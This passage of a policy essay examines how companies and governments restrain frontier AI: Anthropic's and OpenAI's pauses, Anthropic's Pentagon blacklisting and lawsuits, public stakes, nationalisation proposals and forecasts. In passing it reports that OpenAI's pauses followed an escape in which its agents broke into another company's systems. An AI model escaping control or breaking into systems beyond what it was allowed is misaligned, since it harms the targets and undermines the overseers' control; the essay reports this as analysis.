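Amodei published the second part of his essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a very large dataset. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. Anthropic had also held back the general release of some new models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

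Anthropic used the pause to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Dozens of engineers moved from making models more capable to working on safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, so the company will recover part of the lost time. Some of the work would have made business sense even without concern for the public, because it protected the company's model weights, its most valuable property, from theft.

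Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei calls this an experiment. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he has asked Congress to require.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait in Anthropic's voluntary rule absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that once AI takes over its own improvement, it would need six more generations to reach the level he fears. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly meeting his goal. Both totals are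 upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

Outsiders can't easily verify any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the wait. *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that the delay is probably real. Anthropic had listed a delay of more than a month among the risks in its October prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. But Anthropic kept releasing products on time, with Claude Opus 5.5 coming ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares were listed.

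OpenAI responded within hours with its own essay, which The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety techniques improved. They wrote that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Shared limits would stop careful developers from falling behind rivals that take fewer precautions.

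OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published its own progress on this measure and asked other developers to do the same. A shared measure would make promises easier to compare. But much of what makes an agent dangerous comes from later training, in which it learns to complete tasks by trial and error. This training could make a developer's agents far better at hacking without changing the underlying model's perplexity, so other tests would also be needed, as OpenAI accepts.

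### Structures meant to restrain profit

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider interests besides profit. Anthropic warned investors that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, even at the expense of near-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. This legal form protects directors who choose caution but does little to compel them to do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for balancing these interests badly, so a hospital harmed by a model could not sue on those grounds.

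The same prospectus shows that the pressure to compete remains strong. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and writes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Amodei wants to slow the use of AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would not limit its own pace unless the whole industry did, but the 14-day wait has since shown that he was slightly too pessimistic.

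Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to be the stronger restraint. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. They can't dismiss the chief executive, but they appoint a majority of the board, which could. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard.

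Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they vote together. The agreement that governs the trust is secret, but loops presumes that it gives a large majority of shareholders some way to dissolve the trust.

The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each of the seven, including some options. At the price on the morning of 30 November, each holding was worth about $24 billion. Anthropic's structure therefore protects its decisions much better from outside investors' desire for profit than from the founders' own.

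There is no well-documented case of the trust overruling Anthropic's managers. It might have influenced them without the public knowing, since it doesn't have to publish anything. It is also unclear whether the OpenAI foundation's safety committee had any part in the company's pauses.

The best-known test of such a structure came in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors objected, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of whom held shares that were about to become much more valuable. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal power to replace Altman, but they could not make the change last against the opposition of employees and investors the company needed. Anthropic's trustees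 might face the same problem, especially if founders and employees can outvote them.

### Why the companies paused

The simplest explanation for OpenAI's pauses is that it was reacting to damage already done. Both pauses followed an escape, and the September pause ended once OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about. If OpenAI had acted from conscience alone, it might have tightened its security before its agents attacked another company. But it also chose to pause training when it could have fixed the flaws without stopping, which would have been less expensive.

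Fear of liability probably contributed. Each of the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI contacted might have a claim against it, and a second attack would be harder to excuse in court than the first. Liability gives a company a reason to stop testing that leads to break-ins, which is consistent with the pauses in August and September. Liability is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's decision to delay a model that had not yet harmed anyone.

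Companies might also pause to persuade officials that they can police themselves without regulation. Yet Amodei has asked Congress for binding rules, and Altman wants common standards. They may hope to shape rules they consider inevitable. They may also want relief from competitive pressure, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model would predict. A company could want that relief whether it cared about the public or only about keeping up with its rivals.

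The best evidence that conscience influences AI companies is what Anthropic did without an incident forcing it to act. Besides the November delay, Amodei says that the company held back its model Mythos from February to June and probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. Nobody outside the company can confirm how much revenue or time it lost. Its shares rose by about 8% on the morning it announced the later delay, which suggests that investors did not mind, but this is weak evidence because a stock index was adding the company that day, forcing some funds to buy.

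Anthropic also believed it was months ahead when it held Mythos back, and in the race models a leader in that position has room to be careful. That explanation fits OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra less well, because Anthropic had released Opus 5.5, a strong rival, only days before the news. But the shelved model had failed internal tests, and OpenAI released a new version of Astra about two months later.

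## How governments have used their power over AI companies

No government is known to have halted a frontier training run, so there is less evidence about how governments treat safety than about how companies do. The most detailed evidence comes from a dispute in which the US government tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on the military use of its models. Governments have also discussed owning shares in AI companies and have passed a few binding rules.

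### Anthropic's two limits

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months, cleared it for top-secret work and, in July 2025, gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms were looser for the military than for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms and could not see how the military used its models.

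In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, so a promise to obey the law would not protect people enough. For example, an agency can legally buy many kinds of personal data, and AI could easily combine them into a profile of almost everyone.

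Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The public disagreement was therefore about whether a supplier could write such limits into a contract. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had already ordered that every contract for AI services allow any lawful use.

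### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would have a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its models without the restrictions.

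Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Its best-known power lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them before other orders. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000 and jailed for up to a year. The act also lets the government fund extra production and demand information from industry. In 2023 the Biden administration used the information power to order developers to report their largest training runs, but Trump later revoked the order.

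The act does not let the president take over a company. An early version allowed him to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. It is unclear whether the Pentagon could have used the act to force Anthropic to drop its limits. The rules for priority orders normally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept its usual terms of sale or wants something it doesn't supply. The Pentagon could have argued that it was ordering a product Anthropic already sold. Anthropic could have replied that the two limits were among its usual terms, and that a model retrained to refuse less would be a new product.

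Hegseth chose the other option, so the courts did not have to settle this. If the act had worked as he wanted, the result would have been a clear case of soft nationalisation, because Anthropic's shareholders would have kept their shares while the government decided how the military could use the model. His two threats were also hard to reconcile, since he was treating Anthropic as both essential to national security and a danger to it.

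### The blacklisting and the lawsuits

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the military and provide Anthropic with computing power.

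The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws. The laws define a supply-chain risk differently, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

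| | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The government won, 2–1, on 25 September |
| Effect now | An injunction blocks this designation, the ban across government and Hegseth's boycott | The Pentagon can exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts |

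In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then, the government had largely given up its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivering it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company, partly because of what Anthropic had said to the press. Lin thought it odd that the government would say this while remaining interested in Anthropic's work. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

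The appeals court in Washington saw the danger differently. Its majority pointed out that Anthropic could train limits into its models and Claude had already refused some government requests. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the judges thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage". They also ruled that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the judges did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive.

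The evidence for that fear was weak. The refusals in Lin's account happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The majority also cited a dispute over an overseas military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to its tools being used there. The judges' claim that AI models are unpredictable was better supported, but it is also true of the models that replaced Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of the judges, Neomi Rao, called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

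Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries and had not been thinking of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Her objection matters beyond this contract because training a model to refuse dangerous requests is one of the main ways developers make it safe. If the government can treat a supplier as a security risk because its models refuse requests, a company that wants military business has a reason to train its models to refuse less.

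On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Supporters of the request included former CIA director Leon Panetta (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most (2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

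In September the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work to other companies' models, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael said on television the day after Anthropic's listing that the company was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that it barred the use of its models for battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions would go further than the two limits in the court record. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), though its listing was still the largest in history.

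### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI, which signed its own agreement within hours of Trump's order, says its defence contracts contain very similar limits. According to a July statement reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, the directing of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. The third limit was not one of the two that Anthropic lost its contracts over.

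The difference may be who can change the limits. OpenAI's wording, published in February, barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, but Anthropic's ban would have applied regardless of that policy. Michael also claimed that Anthropic expected officials to call it for permission in real time whenever they needed an exception. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in military decisions.

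OpenAI may therefore have won much the same protection more tactfully, or it may have accepted a promise that the Pentagon can easily withdraw. Amodei wrote to his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", but his company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the work. OpenAI has published only parts of the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether he is right.

Competition weakened Anthropic's position in either case. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI quickly signed. A single national developer would have been harder to replace and might have used that advantage to insist on limits. But if the government controlled that developer, the developer could not have bargained independently.

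### How each side reads the dispute

Supporters of the government see its side of the dispute as a defence of democratic control. One is Thayer (2026), who writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Elections give the president authority over the armed forces, and nobody elected Amodei. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy its models elsewhere, but it doesn't justify threatening every military contractor that also did business with Anthropic. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to change suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so.

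Anthropic warns in its petition that the appeals court's ruling would let the government punish companies for refusing Pentagon demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gives the example of a logistics firm that won't send its employees into a war zone without enough protection, which might also count as a supply-chain risk under the court's reasoning.

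The dispute with Anthropic weakens the case that a government would control AI more cautiously than a company. Officials used security powers against a developer because it was more careful than they wanted. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a safe government-led project relies on a board and staff who can refuse to go ahead, but Hegseth called Anthropic's refusal "arrogance and betrayal". Anthropic was able to refuse because it had other customers and could sue, protections that a manager inside a state project would not have had.

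Some of this may be peculiar to one administration, and the courts blocked its most extreme orders. Lin temporarily blocked them on 26 March, about a month after Trump and Hegseth had issued them, and made her final ruling in August. But the appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Anthropic while the judges considered the case.

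### Public shares in AI companies

Some politicians want the state to own part of the AI companies without running them. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed giving equity in them to the public. OpenAI has reportedly discussed a 5% public stake, and Trump has said the government might take stakes in several developers.

A 5% stake in a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at its listing, would be worth $75 billion, or about $220 for each American. If the company paid out 2% of its value each year, each person would receive about $4.40 a year. AI companies would have to become far more valuable, or the stake far larger, before the payments could replace wages lost to AI.

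The same stake would also give the government almost no control, since OpenAI's foundation appoints all its directors and Anthropic's founders can outvote everyone else on most matters. In 2025 the government acquired about 10% of Intel, but took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most questions. To have a say in what AI companies train and release, the government would need a law or a golden share with a veto.

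### The state as shareholder, customer and regulator

The US government already buys AI for its agencies and has begun to regulate the companies that sell it. If it also owned shares in those companies, it would benefit when their price rose, but as a regulator it would sometimes have to do things that make the price fall. Suppose the government owned 5% of a company worth $1 trillion, and stopping a dangerous training run would cut that value by a fifth. Stopping the run would cost the public fund $10 billion, so officials might look for reasons to think the run was safe.

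However, the government already has a larger interest in the companies' profits through tax than a 5% stake would give it. Federal corporate tax takes 21 cents of each dollar of taxable profit, while the stake would entitle the government to about 4 cents of the remaining 79. If an interest in profits of that size would corrupt regulators, the tax should corrupt them more.

Favouritism is the bigger danger. Corporate tax applies to every company, but a stake in OpenAI alone would pay off best if OpenAI beat Anthropic. The government would profit from giving OpenAI its contracts, holding back Anthropic's next model or declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It made that declaration in 2026 without owning shares in either company, and a stake would have made the decision look even worse. A fund that held the same percentage of every developer would solve this problem, but it would still gain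 from weak regulation of the whole industry, so an independent regulator would need to make the safety decisions. Konisky and Teodoro's study of utilities found that regulators were less likely to fine publicly owned plants than private ones, which suggests that this separation would be hard to maintain.

### Proposals for a takeover

Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue for nationalising AI companies that the markets reject. A government could buy such a company cheaply, and its models might still be useful to the public even if they could not earn enough for investors. But investors are unlikely to abandon the company with the best model, so the government would probably get a second-tier developer, along with its debts and contracts for computing power. That might be enough for a public AI service, but it would not give the state control of frontier AI.

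David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout of AI companies in November 2025. He reasoned that the country had at least five frontier developers, so others would replace any that failed. This is a good argument if one company fails because of its own mistakes, but a weaker one if investors lose confidence in all of them at once, which could easily happen because they depend on the same chipmakers and lenders.

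Ackerman wants the government to take over the companies completely, without waiting for them to fail. The Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay a fair price, which for Anthropic alone could be more than a fifth of annual federal spending. His plan would also give the models to an administration that had just tried to remove a company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

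Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, objects to state direction on more general grounds. In his book *Permissionless Innovation*, he argues that people should normally be free to try new technologies without asking permission, and that regulators should deal with problems as they appear. With several private developers, an idea that one rejects can succeed at another, which is less likely under a single state project. His argument is strongest where mistakes are easy to correct. It is much less convincing for a model that might escape human control, because that mistake may be impossible to correct.

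A takeover could also leave the government with a model it couldn't improve. The government could seize the chips, code and weights in a day, but much of what researchers know is tacit knowledge, learned by doing and never fully written down. They remember which training methods failed, and they can often tell that a run is going wrong before the usual measurements show it. The US government has lost such knowledge before. In the 2000s, when it needed more Fogbank, a secret warhead material, it found that it had kept few records of how to make it and that almost all the experts had left. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that the trouble with Fogbank had cost $69 million.

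The government can't make researchers stay after a takeover. The Constitution bans forced labour, and California, where most of the companies are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. If the government bought out their shares, many researchers would also lose a financial reason to stay. A joint venture that kept the existing teams and paid them well would be more likely to succeed, which is perhaps why Aschenbrenner expected one. But AI is taking over more of the work of building AI. If that continues, more of the necessary skill will be in the models, and a government takeover will become easier.

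### Whether governments have slowed the race

The US government has so far done more to speed up the AI race than to slow it. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI. In September 2026 he rejected guardrails for AI, saying the only one the country needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). US export controls, however, slow Chinese developers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead lets the leader be more careful, but Trump has shown little interest in using the US lead that way.

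On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and a company that ignores it risks only embarrassment. The accord doesn't require any company to slow down, though it may help outsiders find out whether companies follow their own rules.

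The United States and China also agreed in September to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. The channel could help if American AI agents broke into Chinese computers, since American officials could quickly explain that it was an accident. But it doesn't limit what either country builds. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that a joint pause requires each side to see what the other is developing, which would mean sharing much more information. Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official who now leads OpenAI's national security initiatives, advised caution about such sharing in November. According to Broadband Breakfast, she said the United States should know what information it could expect in return for its own.

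The binding rules come mostly from the European Union and American states.

| Measure | What developers must do | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models, and report serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue; the European Commission can take a model off the EU market |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
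| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Nothing; companies may offer the government early access to new models | Nothing |

The European law is the strongest of these, because losing access to the EU market would hurt any large developer. The fines under the American state laws are too small to matter much to companies worth around a trillion dollars, so those laws work mainly by making companies publish information that others can use against them. California may go further, since its attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the company's testing practices. OpenAI called the suit unfair.

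None of these rules requires a developer to get permission before starting a training run. In July 2026 the EU also postponed its requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 or later. The clearest slowdowns of 2026 were therefore those that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on themselves, though both had asked governments for common rules.

### How China directs its AI companies

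The Chinese government has considerably more power over its country's AI companies than the US government has over American ones, mostly without owning them. A company must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. Officials check, among other things, that the model's answers reflect "core socialist values". They can also require changes to products that are already popular. As rules on humanlike AI approached in July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable some of their custom agents, according to the South China Morning Post.

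The Chinese state sometimes takes shares as well, but more for influence than for money. In 2021 a state-backed fund acquired 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary and one of the three seats on its board. That stake probably gives officials more influence than a 5% holding with no special rights would give the US government in OpenAI.

Beijing's control has sometimes slowed China's AI companies. In 2025 officials discouraged them from buying some of Nvidia's chips so that they would use Chinese ones instead. DeepSeek, one of the country's leading developers, reportedly delayed a model after officials encouraged it to train on Huawei chips and the attempt failed. The government accepted slower progress, hoping to depend less on the United States.

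China's example shows that a state can closely direct private developers while they continue to compete. It is much weaker evidence that such a state would make AI safer. Chinese officials have mainly used their power to control political speech and build up domestic industry, and there is no publicly known case of them stopping a training run because a model might cause a catastrophe. A Chinese company that received an order like Hegseth's would also be unlikely to persuade a court to block it.

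## Precedents, forecasts and opinion surveys

Governments have so far influenced frontier AI mostly without running it. Forecasters have estimated how likely that is to change, and pollsters have asked Americans whether it should. Forecasts and polls cannot show which policy would be wise, because forecasters may dread a government project they expect, and most people may support a policy without having heard its drawbacks.

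### How often the US government has controlled important inventions

A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which something happened. If three in ten new restaurants in a town close within a year, 30% is a sensible first guess for the chance that the next one will. That guess then needs adjusting for whatever makes the new case different.

Bill Anderson-Samways, who studies AI policy, compiled a list of 27.5 important inventions from 1886 to 2023 (some cases count only in part), including the automobile, the laser and the first synthetic virus. He chose technologies that resemble AGI because they had uses across the whole economy, were the goal of a scientific field, or could serve both civilian and military purposes. A later analysis of his list counts the US government as in control if it could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying an invention.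 Where several organisations developed the same invention, the analysis credits the government with a fraction of it, such as one third for the digital computer. By this count, the US government controlled 7.7 of the 27.5 inventions, or 28%.

This figure is rough because there are so few cases. Even if the list were a random sample of important inventions, the true rate could plausibly be between about 15% and 47%.

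The rate of government control was higher in wartime and for expensive projects. The US government controlled 35% of the inventions from the world wars and the Cold War, compared with 19% of those from peacetime. It controlled 38% of those that would cost more than $1 billion at the scale of today's economy, compared with 24% of cheaper ones. Frontier AI is expensive, and relations with China may come to resemble a cold war. But giving the costly inventions three times as much weight raises the overall rate only to 31%. The government also controlled just three of the eight costly inventions. If one of those three had been private, the rate would be 25%, almost the same as for cheaper ones. The wartime inventions nearly all come from one period, 1914 to 1991, so something else about those decades could explain the higher rate.

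Critics object to how the list classifies some inventions. It records no government control over the decoding of the human genome, although the US government started the public project and paid for much of it. It also records none over the airplane because the Wright brothers worked independently, but the big American aircraft makers worked for the military in the Second World War. Reclassifying both would raise the rate to 35%. The list also mixes broad fields such as nanotechnology with single experiments and omits obvious candidates such as the gene-editing method CRISPR.

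The airplane also raises the harder problem of deciding when an invention happens. Scientists devised the first artificial neural networks in the 1940s and 1950s, with little government involvement according to one critic. If the first version counts as the invention, AI is already a private invention, whatever governments do next. The reply is that nobody knows whether the decisive step towards AGI will be a scientific breakthrough or a huge increase in scale, so it makes sense to include inventions at different stages. That is fair, but it means the 28% figure is only a starting point.

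### A workshop of forecasters and policy experts

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, held a three-hour online workshop to gather estimates from six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The experts had worked in places such as the Pentagon, the CIA and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, describes the workshop and its results.

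The main question was how likely a government-led project would be to build and acquire the first AI that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster. Participants had to assume that this AI was first developed in the United States by the end of 2035.

The average answer was 34% overall, 28% among the forecasters and 40% among the policy experts. Participants also gave a range that they were 90% confident would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. The average range was 11% to 61%. Discussion hardly changed anyone's mind, so the disagreement probably wasn't due to facts that some participants knew and others didn't.

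The remaining 66% covers much more than a free market, because a project is government-led only if the government both controls training and acquires the model. It includes futures in which a regulator can stop any training run but never receives the model, and futures in which the government acquires the model only after a company has finished it. Three participants considered the latter more likely than a government-led project.

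The workshop's participants saw data on 35 past American innovations. Government-led projects accounted for 23% of past AI advances, 40% of technologies with uses across the economy, and 57% of those with both civilian and military uses. They also accounted for 63% of ambitious technologies that scientists had set out to build and 78% of megaprojects, which cost more than 0.1% of GDP. A statistical tool that weighted these five groups equally put the probability of a government-led AI project at 59%, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates because of the data, but the average was still far below 59%.

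They were right to be wary of the megaprojects, which three of them cited as a reason for raising their estimates. Governments may have led most of those projects because few companies could afford them, whereas the largest AI companies already spend on that scale. The 23% for past AI advances may understate the chance that the government will lead the development of transformative AI, because most of those advances probably had little immediate military value and so gave it less reason to lead them.

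Participants also divided the 34% among five types of project.

| Type of project | Probability | A reason to expect it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more developers | 14% | The government would not have to pick a winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
| One company under a voluntary contract | 9% | Companies already want to build such a system and would welcome the money | The government would have to pick a winner |
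| Government laboratory | 4% | The government could ban private AGI research and hire the researchers | Its laboratories are far behind in chips and talent |
| Nationalisation partway through | 4% | A sudden disaster could demand quick action | Employees might resign in protest |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | A military rival might develop very advanced AI | Companies are already trying to build it |

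The 4% for nationalisation covers only one kind of takeover, in which a company begins the project and a government laboratory finishes it. A takeover before the project began would count as a government laboratory, and one after training would not count. The consortium and the voluntary contract account for about two thirds of the total, so participants mostly expected a government-led project to rely on private developers, much as the Manhattan Project did.

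If a government-led project built the system, participants saw a 46% chance that the Pentagon or an intelligence agency would control it (53% among policy experts and 40% among forecasters). Given the 34% chance that a government-led project builds the system, the overall chance that the military or an intelligence agency would run the project that builds it is roughly 16%. Participants reasoned that national security would be the main motive for such a project, and that Congress funds the Pentagon more readily than other departments. They also gave reasons why the Department of Energy might be chosen instead, citing its supercomputers and the difficulty of employing foreign researchers on a military project. Which agency has control matters for safety, because the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop its limits.

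*The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* warns that there is little evidence that such panels forecast well over several years. The organisers invited 26 people and 11 came. A different 11 might have given a noticeably different average.

### Why the two sets of inventions differ

The workshop's 59% and the base rate of 28% both draw on Anderson-Samways's research, but the workshop kept only innovations from the United States. The earlier list includes foreign inventions such as the automobile, which the US government could hardly have controlled. Each of these adds to the total of 27.5 inventions but not to the 7.7 counted as under US government control. If ten of the inventions were foreign, for example, that 7.7 would be 44% of the remaining 17.5.

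The workshop also added two groups, the megaprojects and the past AI advances. It used its own definition of a government-led project instead of asking whether the government could make at least half of the important decisions.

American cases are the better guide for a question that assumes the AI comes from the United States. But leaving out international work also removed the Human Genome Project, which other countries helped carry out. The workshop's data is therefore of little use for estimating the chances of a project that the United States shares with its allies, like the one MacAskill proposes.

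### Forecasts and events since the workshop

Some events since the workshop make a government-led project look more likely. Participants gave legal compulsion only a 3% chance, and five of them thought a foreign military breakthrough would make it more likely. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic over a contract dispute. The threat concerned the use of finished models, so it would not have met the workshop's definition, but it showed that officials would consider compulsion over something much less serious than a foreign breakthrough.

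Fast AI progress may make government control less likely. Four participants thought the government would act too slowly if the system arrived within several years. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This makes an early arrival more plausible, though the speedup is still far short of tenfold.

Most public forecasts address a different question. *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, covers any American AI company or project before 2029. The pooled forecast from 82 users was 20% in November 2025, and Metaculus has also listed it at 23%. Forecasts on another Metaculus question, which Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite, put the chance that a government project would be the one to develop transformative AI at 13%.

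The prediction market Kalshi, where people bet real money, has shown higher odds than Metaculus. Its contract pays out if the US government takes operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030. The price implied a probability of 37% on 18 March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap (2026), and between 34% and 43% in April, according to Octagon AI. Kalshi's question covers one more year than Metaculus's, but at a constant yearly risk, the extra year would raise Metaculus's 20% only to about 25%. The rest of the gap may mean very little, because traders had bought only 419 contracts, which would pay out $419 in total.

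None of these figures updates the workshop's 34%. If the government took over a small AI startup, the Metaculus and Kalshi questions could both resolve as "yes", even if a private company went on to build the most capable model. A new government laboratory could also build that model without the government taking over any company. The forecasts agree only that a takeover or a government-led project is a serious possibility but less likely than not, which is some evidence against Aschenbrenner's confident prediction of a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

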